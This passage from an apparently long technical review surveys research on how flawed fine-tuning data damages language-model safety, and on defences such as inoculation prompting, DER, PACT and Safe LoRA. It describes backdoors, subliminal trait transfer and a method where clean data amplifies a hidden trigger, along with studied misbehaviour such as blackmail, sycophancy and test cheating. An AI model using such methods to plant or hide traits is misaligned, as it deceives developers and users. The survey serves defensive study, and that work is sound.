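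Other problems were harder to anticipate. DPO taught the model to add web links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. It also taught the model to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, although its overall sycophancy score hardly changed. One cluster of preference pairs rewarded fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish, which few developers would think to test for.

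To check the method, Goodfire added references to goblins to some of the data, which made the model mention goblins in about half of its responses, even in unrelated contexts. The audit found the planted examples, and the interventions removed the behaviour. This is a useful positive control, although the researchers knew what they were looking for.

The interventions didn't fix every problem the audit found. They reduced the invented links and the physics flattery but didn't eliminate either. Goodfire, which is building these methods into a product, also chose its own case studies, so the audit doesn't show how many unwanted lessons it missed.

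### Traits that survive removal

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* traces most safety-relevant traits of Gemini models to the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Yet removing fine-tuning examples that show a bad trait often works poorly as a remedy. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal report from June 2026, investigates why.

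The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year was 2026, expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data, changing only the source of the answers. The date doubts and the blackmail appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the team used the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

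The team then singled out 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date.

| Answers to date prompts | Answers to other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Gemini | Original | Yes |
| Original | Gemini | No |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini | Yes |

Gemini's answers to the date prompts were enough to cause the trait. Replacing those answers prevented it, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for blackmail, with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

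One possible reason is that the other answers contain milder signs of the trait that a filter can't detect. Another is that those answers still suggest a character who would doubt the date, as the persona account would predict. In either case, after deletion the model's response to the affected prompts depends on what it learns from the remaining data, whereas a replacement answer teaches it directly how to respond. In Epifano's experiment with medical advice, correcting bad answers also worked better than deleting them.

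The evidence on dates is clearer than the evidence on blackmail. Almost any partial switch to Gemini's answers raised the blackmail rate, even a switch on only 89 prompts that involved refusals, so role-play can't be the whole cause. Changing the source of the answers doesn't always work either, since distress depended mainly on the prompts in the training data and very little on which model had answered them.

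### Traits with no visible trace in the data

Training data can pass on a trait even when it contains nothing for a filter to detect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. Misalignment can spread in the same way. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. The DeepMind team therefore doubts that it explains their results, because their student and teacher were different Gemini models and answers from unrelated models also passed on traits.

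Training settings strongly affect how often a student model shows its teacher's preference. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time when all its weights were updated, and 87 percent of the time when it was trained with a LoRA correction of rank 1, the smallest possible. Penalties that keep the weights near their starting values also strengthened the effect, as did adding more lists.

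This is awkward for developers, because in Guo and colleagues' experiments LoRA protected refusals better than updating all the weights did. Restricting weight updates in this way can evidently preserve refusals and also help a hidden preference spread.

Feng and colleagues also studied a version in which the teacher answered Alpaca instructions in ordinary text. Rules and an LLM judge removed every answer that seemed to reveal the teacher's preference, but students still acquired it. Later work found that people and LLM judges could often identify the preference from subtle traces in the remaining answers, so the filter was partly at fault and the result does not prove that the signal is undetectable.

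Subliminal learning is probably a small risk with scraped data. Chatbot text on the open web comes from many models, most of which have a different base model from the one being trained and don't all share one hidden preference. The risk is greater when a developer trains on answers from a single other model built on the same base model.

### When clean data strengthens bad examples

Filters also rely on the idea that a bad example does the same harm whatever surrounds it, or less harm in a larger clean dataset. Earlier research on backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden behaviour, cast doubt on whether diluting bad data makes it safe. In pretraining experiments with simple backdoors, Anthropic and its collaborators found that about 250 bad documents were enough to create one, regardless of the size of the dataset. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues,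 2026) found that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of bad examples.

The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered 72 percent of questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't.

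Longer training doesn't explain this, because students trained for just as many steps on the 5,000 lists alone still never used German. In datasets of 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists came from the German-speaking model, and fell to zero when all or none of the lists came from it.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a set of weights to data while penalising large ones. The following simplified version uses invented numbers. Let $y$ be 1 if an example comes from the German-speaking model and 0 otherwise. Let $x$ be 1 if the task is to write a list, and $z$ be 1 if the prompt mentions Michael. Suppose the task is a three times stronger signal than the name. The regression chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise

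$$\sum_i \left(y_i - 3a\,x_i - b\,z_i\right)^2 + a^2 + b^2$$

With ten bad examples and no clean ones, the task and the name always occur together, so the data don't determine which of them goes with German. Because $a$ counts three times, a small $a$ fits the data with a lower penalty than a large $b$, and the task gets most of the credit. Adding clean lists, where the task occurs without German, shifts the credit to the name.

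| Clean examples added to 10 bad ones | Credit to the task ($3a$) | Credit to the name ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

If Michael then asks for a short story, $x$ is 0 and $z$ is 1, so the predicted tendency to answer in German is $b$, which rises from 0.10 to 0.90 although the bad examples haven't changed. The calculation also reproduces the peak at intermediate proportions of bad examples. In a dataset of ten examples, $b$ is 0 with no bad ones, 0.72 with five and 0.10 with ten.

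The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user named Michael, each answered with an obsolete 19th-century bird name. The model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1 percent of its answers to Michael. After they added 20,000 examples with other users and modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9 percent.

They saw a smaller effect with examples of cheating on tests, which they paired with a system prompt that asked for cheating (inoculation prompting). Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time when all the data was bad, and 15.7 percent when 80 percent of it was clean. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

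No screening score for a single example can fully predict its effect, because the effect depends on the rest of the dataset. A developer could train a test model on only the suspicious examples, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing them with good data.

However, the bad examples need a shared feature that the clean ones lack, and the clean ones have to resemble the bad ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. A scrape could meet these conditions by accident, for example if most of its hostile replies came from one forum with a distinctive layout, but nobody appears to have tested that.

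The number of bad examples also matters. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on 100 obsolete bird names instead of 600, keeping the total amount of data the same, the rate of 19th-century answers fell from 77.3 percent to 7.7 percent. A filter can therefore prevent a backdoor without removing every bad example, as long as few enough remain.

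## Tests of safer training methods and of repair afterwards

Screening rarely catches every bad example, and fine-tuning on clean data can still weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Developers can also change how they train a model, or try to repair it afterwards. These methods can make the model learn its new task less well or refuse harmless requests.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest method is to add refusals to the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they took questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, mostly refusals.

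When trained without safety examples, the model answered 44 of 50 malicious instructions unsafely. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 3 to 5 percent of the data, made its answers much less harmful and changed its scores on three general benchmarks by less than a point. With 2,000, however, it was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. Models trained to refuse questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions.

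LLaMA had no prior safety training, so the experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, which isn't quite the same as protecting refusals it already has.

### Methods from continual learning

*Unforgotten Safety* tests that second case. The researchers first gave Llama-2 7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on maths problems, film reviews or code. In some runs they replaced 10 percent of the task data with harmful examples.

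Their most reliable method was dark experience replay (DER). It stores some safety prompts $x$ together with the safe model's logits $z$, which are its raw scores for each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it penalises any change in those scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The model must keep refusing about as confidently as before, which is stricter than requiring only that it produce the same refusal.

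Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety examples. It penalises changes in the model's last hidden state on the new task's own data. A-GEM compares the task gradient $g$ with the gradient $s$ from stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that $g \cdot s$ is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

The table gives percentages for the maths task. Llama Guard classified answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The last two columns show results for models trained on data in which 10 percent of the examples were harmful.

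| Method | Unsafe answers, clean data | Unsafe answers, 10% harmful | Maths accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Mixed-in safety examples | not listed | 5.8 | 21.4 | not listed |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 20.8 | 14.4 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 20.4 | 3.0 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 20.6 | not listed |

Plain mixing achieved most of the benefit. DER improved on it by 0.5 to 5.5 points across the three tasks, but the model trained with DER refused many more harmless requests than the ordinary model. The study gives no refusal rate for the model before fine-tuning, so some of those refusals may come from the initial safety training. DER also needed few stored examples. Cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised the rate of unsafe answers only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent.

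LwF looks like the best compromise, but its rates of unsafe answers are suspicious because they are identical for clean and contaminated data on all three tasks (2.7, 2.1 and 4.3 percent). At 20 percent harmful data, its rate for maths rises to 55.6 percent. If someone copied the clean results into the wrong table, LwF may already fail at 10 percent harmful data. DER's rate is still only 4.8 percent at 30 percent harmful data.

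Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety, did poorly. On clean maths data it left 44.8 percent of answers unsafe, and it cut the coding score from 20.7 to 8.5 percent.

### Protecting the tokens that carry refusals

If refusals depend on a few words, a developer could protect the model's use of those words and let the rest of its behaviour change. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, had Qwen2.5 7B Instruct write safe answers to harmful questions. They then selected the 50 tokens whose probability in those answers was highest relative to the base model. These include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also the comma.

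Raising the scores of these tokens in Qwen2.5 7B cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect. The test used only harmful prompts, so the change might also have made the model refuse harmless ones.

The training method PACT adds a penalty when predictions for the 50 tokens drift from those of the original model. But the original model also becomes less likely to refuse when it has to continue a harmful answer from a training example. PACT therefore blends in the predictions that the original model makes without seeing the user's prompt, mainly near the start of the answer.

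After ordinary fine-tuning on data that was 10 percent harmful, Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to about 95 percent of HarmBench requests. PACT reduced this to between 13.5 and 29.5 percent, depending on the task, and lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Limiting the penalty to a few tokens explains little of this reduction. On a news classification task, the harmful answer rate was 73 percent with a penalty on the whole vocabulary and 69 percent with a penalty on only the 50 tokens. Giving the most important tokens more weight lowered the rate to 51.5 percent, and blending in the predictions made without the prompt lowered it to 10.5 percent.

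On the clean version of that task, ordinary fine-tuning barely affected safety, but PACT still lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

Protecting the start of a refusal may not be enough either. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, on harmful examples. For 32 requests, the fine-tuned model still had at least a 90 percent probability of opening with a refusal. In 22 of those cases, it began to refuse and then supplied harmful content. Qi and colleagues had found that a refusal opening nearly always led to a refusal, but they tested base models that had not been trained to comply with harmful requests.

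Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, therefore trains the model on complete refusals and also preserves its first-token predictions. It uses only eight safety prompts. Averaged over several models and tests, it lowered the rate of harmful answers by 72 percentage points compared with undefended training, and the models refused 2.7 percent of harmless requests. The study also supports the idea that models can stop refusing harmful requests while still detecting them. After harmful fine-tuning, simple classifiers could still use the model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, with an AUC above 0.97 in the later layers.

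### Asking for the bad trait during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt that requested the unwanted trait, fine-tuned as usual, and removed the prompt before using the model. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers in capitalised Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". After they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

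They then tried the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tests and unpopular tastes. The prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on. For example, a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

Tan and colleagues think the method works because the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so the model has less to learn from them and less reason to change its general behaviour. On the persona account, a malicious answer from a model told to be malicious is weak evidence about its usual character. Results on insecure code support this explanation, since a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, while a nearly identical one that left them out did not.

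This is a problem with unfiltered data, because the developer has to know what to ask for. The developer doesn't always have to label each bad example. In a test with a hidden trigger, one prompt describing a model that turns malicious when it sees "an unusual token" protected against the trigger without identifying the trigger or the affected examples. But a short prompt can't describe a scraped dataset with many unrelated faults.

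The trait can also return when a user's prompt resembles the inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with models prone to identify as Hitler after fine-tuning, which they inoculated with an instruction to answer personal questions as a famous 20th-century person might. Without a system prompt, 2 percent of the inoculated models' answers were misaligned, compared with 11 percent for models without inoculation. With some system prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13 percent. Tan and colleagues also found that "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment, although they had never used that sentence in training.

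A newer variant, described in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), uses an invented token associated with quarantine and has the same weakness. After fine-tuning on risky advice, every cue tested raised misalignment, and even a negated version of the inoculation prompt often did so. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to restore the inoculation prompt after fine-tuning and train the model to answer as it would without the prompt. The bird-name experiments showed that mixing in clean data can sharpen the difference in behaviour between prompts.

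### Preference losses for flipped labels

Preference training allows a more exact correction if the developer knows the share $\varepsilon$ of labels that are flipped. Let $p$ be the probability, implied by the model being trained, that the truly better answer is preferred. The DPO loss is $A = -\log p$ when the label is correct and $B = -\log(1-p)$ when it is flipped.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two corrections. The first starts from the probability of seeing a correct label in noisy data, which is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. The negative logarithm of this is the exact loss for noisy data. Because the logarithm is concave, that loss can't exceed a simpler weighted average, the conservative loss:

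$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon B$$

For a flipped label, $A$ and $B$ trade places.

The second correction looks for a combination $aA + bB$ that equals the clean loss $A$ on average. Labels are correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped otherwise, so the requirement is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(aA + bB) + \varepsilon(aB + bA) = A$$

Matching the terms gives $(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b = 1$ and $\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b = 0$. Solving these gives the unbiased loss:

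$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unb}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose one answer is always better, 20 percent of the labels are backwards, and the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.9. Then $A$ is 0.11 and $B$ is 2.30.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average | Value of $p$ with the lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
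| Conservative | 0.54 | 1.86 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Unbiased | −0.63 | 3.03 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Only the unbiased loss has the same average as the loss on clean data. At $p = 0.9$, ordinary DPO would pull the model back towards 0.80, and the conservative loss would pull it back further. The exact loss for noisy data would also be lowest at 1.00 here, so the conservative loss is less accurate because it simplifies the exact one.

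The unbiased loss cancels errors across many examples but gives each flipped pair more influence than ordinary DPO does. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many examples as training on clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate. This is 2.8 times as many at 20 percent noise and 25 times at 40 percent. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves a related weakness in another noise-tolerant loss, Dr. DPO. A flipped pair keeps influencing the result however low a probability the model assigns to its label.

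Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with 40 percent of the labels flipped. The average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for the conservative loss and 0.99 for the unbiased loss, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. They then used HH-RLHF with its existing label errors. For Llama-2 7B, the unbiased loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO and 39 percent for the conservative loss.

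The second result is less certain because nobody knows the true flip rate in HH-RLHF. The researchers tried four values with the unbiased loss, chose 10 percent, and used the same value for the conservative loss. This is well below the share of labels that automatic checks had flagged, which may mean that many flagged labels are close calls, or that real mistakes aren't the random flips that the derivation assumes. Neither experiment measured refusals.

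### Editing the weights afterwards

Safe LoRA works after fine-tuning and needs no data. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract a base model's weights from those of its chat version, layer by layer. They treat the difference $V$ as the direction of safety training. For a LoRA update $\Delta W$, they compute

$$C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. If the result points in a sufficiently different direction from $\Delta W$, they replace the update in that layer with $C\,\Delta W$.

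Llama-2 7B Chat failed to refuse 86.7 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on clean Alpaca data, and Safe LoRA cut this to 6.7 percent. The average harmfulness rating fell from 2.25 to 1.09 out of 5, so many of the original non-refusals can't have been very harmful. When the training data was 1,000 chat summaries plus 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA changed only seven layers and cut non-refusals from 45.5 to 8.8 percent. The quality of the summaries hardly changed.

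It's less clear that the method works by keeping the safe part of an update. A true projection would leave that part at full size, but $C$ also rescales it. If $V$ had 4,096 singular values (its stretching factors in different directions) that were all 0.1, $C$ would shrink every update to 0.16 percent of its size, almost deleting the fine-tuning in the chosen layers. This explanation fits one result from Hsu and colleagues. When they edited every layer of a model trained only on harmful examples, its safety and quality scores were almost exactly those of the original model. Comparing the method with simply deleting the same layers' updates would settle the question.

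Hsu and colleagues also report that mixing safety examples into Alpaca barely helped, but they added only ten to a dataset of about 50,000. Safe LoRA has had mixed results in other groups' tests, perhaps partly because of the settings they used. In the PACT experiments, it kept Llama 3.1 8B about as safe as the original after training on maths, but gave Qwen2.5 7B no protection after training on film reviews.

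### Repair with more training

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent misaligned. The 35 steps of secure code would add up to 140 examples, but the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

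The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good data on an unrelated topic can evidently stop misbehaviour from spreading to other topics without removing it from the original one.

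*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests whether restoring a model's sense of its own identity reduces emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning that caused the misalignment had generally left models no better than chance at recognising their own writing. Training them to recognise it again brought misalignment close to its level before that fine-tuning, averaged over three models and three datasets. Training on correct answers or on MMLU questions did the same, so the result doesn't show that restoring identity caused the improvement. Self-recognition training also left somewhat more errors on TruthfulQA.

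These repairs may be slower than they appear. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared when they controlled for response length. Training on a few short, ordinary answers might lower a model's misalignment score by changing the style of its replies, before its underlying tendencies have changed as much.

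### Why the damage from junk posts lasted longer

More instruction training only partly repaired the model that Xing and colleagues had trained on junk posts. Their study and the one on wrong answers measured different things, so the results don't show whether junk does deeper damage than wrong answers.

The OpenAI team counted answers that crossed a threshold for malice or illegality, so a model could keep a weaker form of the tendency and still give no answers that count. Xing and colleagues measured reasoning, use of long texts and average harmfulness, and those scores reflect any remaining loss. The gap that remained after repair in their study also includes the general effect of continued pretraining. Neither team ran the other's main tests on its repaired models.

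The repair data also differed. Secure code is the direct opposite of the insecure code that caused the problem, whereas Alpaca was poorly suited to restoring either reasoning or refusals.

The two kinds of damage may still differ in how much repair they need. If training on wrong answers mostly makes a different character more likely, a little contrary evidence could shift the model back. Long reasoning is a skill that takes many correct steps in a row, so restoring it may take more practice. But the studies also used models of very different sizes and different kinds of training. A fair test would apply both kinds of damage to one model, then use the same repair data and measures.

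### How noisy the test data was

Few of these experiments used data with natural errors.

| Method | Data that caused or threatened the damage |
|---|---|
| Safety examples, continual learning, PACT, Safe LoRA | Clean datasets, with or without added harmful examples |
| SafeHold | Mainly harmful examples |
| Inoculation prompting | Deliberately insecure code, cheating and odd tastes |
| Unbiased preference loss | Artificial flips, and HH-RLHF with its natural errors |
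| Re-alignment with good data | Deliberately insecure code |
| Self-recognition training | Three datasets chosen to cause emergent misalignment |
| More instruction training, after junk posts | Real social media posts |

Adding harmful examples to clean data is a reasonable test of whether a method protects refusals, but a much weaker test of how it handles noise. A wrong answer to an ordinary medical question doesn't conflict with any stored refusal, so DER or mixed-in safety examples could preserve a model's refusals while it learns to give bad advice. A developer who trains on forum posts would therefore need to check coherence and honesty separately, even if the refusal rate hadn't changed.

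## How the resulting behaviour is measured, and where measurement fails

Incoherence can look like a loss of safety, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found when they measured both ability and safety in small models after harmless fine-tuning.

### One-letter answers that count as harmful

The researchers fine-tuned the assistant versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B on five datasets. Three have answers of normal length: Alpaca, GSM8K and Science10k, a set of science questions with written reasoning. The other two have very short answers, a single letter in ARC and "True" or "False" in BoolQ. They tried four LoRA settings for each combination of model and dataset, and saved the model after each of five passes over the data.

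The safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as harmful or not. For some models, an evaluator from SORRY-Bench also checked whether the answers complied with the requests.

After training on ARC or BoolQ, some models also gave one-word replies to the safety prompts, and Llama Guard marked many of these as unsafe. In one example, a user confessed to a murder and asked how to destroy the evidence, and Llama Guard rated the model's reply, "FALSE", as unsafe. Training on ARC apparently raised the harmful answer rate from 27.0 to 48.7 percent for Qwen3 4B and from 6.8 to 35.8 percent for Qwen3 8B. Both models also got better at ARC, so a developer who looked only at task accuracy and the safety score would have concluded that they were skilled but dangerous.

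Low scores can be just as misleading. Qwen3 4B's rate fell to 5.2 percent after training on BoolQ, but if the model was answering "True" or "False" to everything, the drop isn't evidence of safer behaviour. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores, since harmfulness ratings tended to rise with perplexity.

### Results that depend on the checkpoint, the measure and the prompts

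Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell. After five passes, the two 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B was safer, and only Llama 3.2 1B was less safe on average. Measuring safety after only one pass would have shown more damage. Task accuracy was usually highest at the end, so developers would probably use the later checkpoints.

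Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also trained for five passes but found no such recovery in Llama 3.2 1B or Mistral 7B. They used a learning rate ten times lower, but it may matter more that they counted compliance, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful answers. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose.

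Both trends can be real, because a model can comply with a harmful request without producing anything harmful. Fraser and colleagues asked their models for insults to use against a relative at dinner. The Llama model made a bland remark about the economy, which scored 0.04 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The Mistral model wrote a list of insults that scored 0.90. The SORRY-Bench evaluator counted both as compliance.

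The choice of test prompts can reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model safer. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was much safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set taken from BeaverTails.

All this makes remedies hard to compare. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA, which edits the weights after fine-tuning, on the four datasets other than Alpaca. The table shows some results for the checkpoints with the best task accuracy.

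| Model and dataset | Harmful, original | Harmful, ordinary LoRA | Harmful, Safe LoRA | Accuracy, ordinary → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 68.5 → 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Science10k | 5.1% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 74.1 → 69.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 76.8 → 81.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, Science10k | 6.8% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 77.7 → 75.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.8% | 86.9 → 85.9 |

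Safe LoRA lowered the harmful answer rate in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, raised it in 4 and left it almost unchanged in 2. The paper says that Safe LoRA improved safety for both Llama models, but this is true only if the developer picks the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint instead of the most accurate one. The large improvement on ARC may also be partly due to more coherent output, since Safe LoRA reduced the number of garbled replies.

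### Temperature and random seeds

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models on Alpaca and on Dolly with five random seeds, then tested them on 440 harmful prompts at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature raised the average compliance rate of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

Changing only the random seed could change the result considerably. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes complied with 73 to 82 percent of requests, a difference of about 40 prompts. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly, usually more after fine-tuning than before. When asked to insult Asian students, one model produced a rebuke in one run and the insults in another.

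*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that even at temperature 0, an average of 7.8 percent of refusal decisions flipped between runs, compared with 19.4 percent at temperature 1. It recommends at least three answers per prompt, because a single answer put 7.6 percent of prompts in the wrong category.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly prompts. This did far less damage than training on the original answers, so most of the harm came from the unfamiliar content or style of those answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it became safer than the original model. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards. If so, such an experiment measures the combined effect of the data and the safeguards.

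### How a judge's mistakes distort a rate

Suppose a judge correctly flags a share $s$ of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). If the true rate of harmful answers is $r$, the measured rate will on average be

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. Realistic values for $s$ and $f$ come from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, which compares GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with human labels for 200 answers. The judge missed 13 of 112 harmful answers, so $s$ is about 0.88, and wrongly flagged 1 of 88 harmless ones, so $f$ is about 0.011.

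This judge would flag about 18.6 percent of a model's answers if 20 percent were harmful, and about 2.0 percent if only 1 percent were harmful. In the second case, more than half of the flagged answers would be false alarms. The paper's conclusion that the judge slightly understates harm holds only when the true rate is above about 9 percent. That threshold is uncertain, because one false alarm in 88 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 6 percent.

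Solving the equation for $r$ gives a correction:

$$r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both error rates from answers that people have labelled. In one of their examples, where the judge has error rates of 10 and 30 percent, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for a weak judge, because $s-f$ is then close to zero.

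If a judge flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and a share $f$ of harmless ones, and these rates are the same for two models, the measured gap between the models is $s-f$ times the true gap. The judge then makes a real difference look smaller but doesn't create a false one. It can create a false one when the rates differ between models. For example, Llama Guard's false alarms on one-word replies could make a model trained on noisy data look more harmful than its control even if neither gave any harmful answers. People therefore need to check answers from both models.

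Different judges can also disagree about the same answers. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a DeepSeek judge agreed on 90 percent of 400 answers, mostly because both rated the large majority safe. Both flagged only 36 of the 75 answers that at least one flagged. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, reports that the safety judge PolyGuard wrongly flagged 69 percent of safe answers to rephrased questions. Some judges also mark down harmless swearing.

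### What a score of zero allows

If a model gives harmful answers at a rate $r$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-r)^n$. For 200 answers, this probability is 5 percent when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

If a model gives no harmful answers in a test of 200, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. A service that gives a million answers to similar prompts could then produce up to 15,000 harmful ones. To lower this limit to 0.1 percent, a tester needs about 3,000 answers with none harmful. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent between two models, a tester needs about 2,300 answers from each.

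These figures assume that the judge never misses a harmful answer. If it catches 88 percent of them, the upper limit after 200 answers rises to 1.7 percent. If it catches only a fifth, the limit rises to 7.5 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer transaction agents, points out that a judge's score of zero can't be used to set any upper limit on the true rate without independent human data.

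The questions must also cover enough different situations. Asking eight questions 25 times each yields 200 answers but little evidence of how the model would answer a ninth. Domingues and colleagues tested 104 fine-tuned models on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment and on about 3,200 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. The overall amount of change measured by the two tests was strongly correlated (0.84). But models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions while becoming more discriminatory, and models trained on bad maths answers scored zero while becoming more deceptive. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 percent differed substantially in at least one kind of misbehaviour.

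### What dropping incoherent answers does

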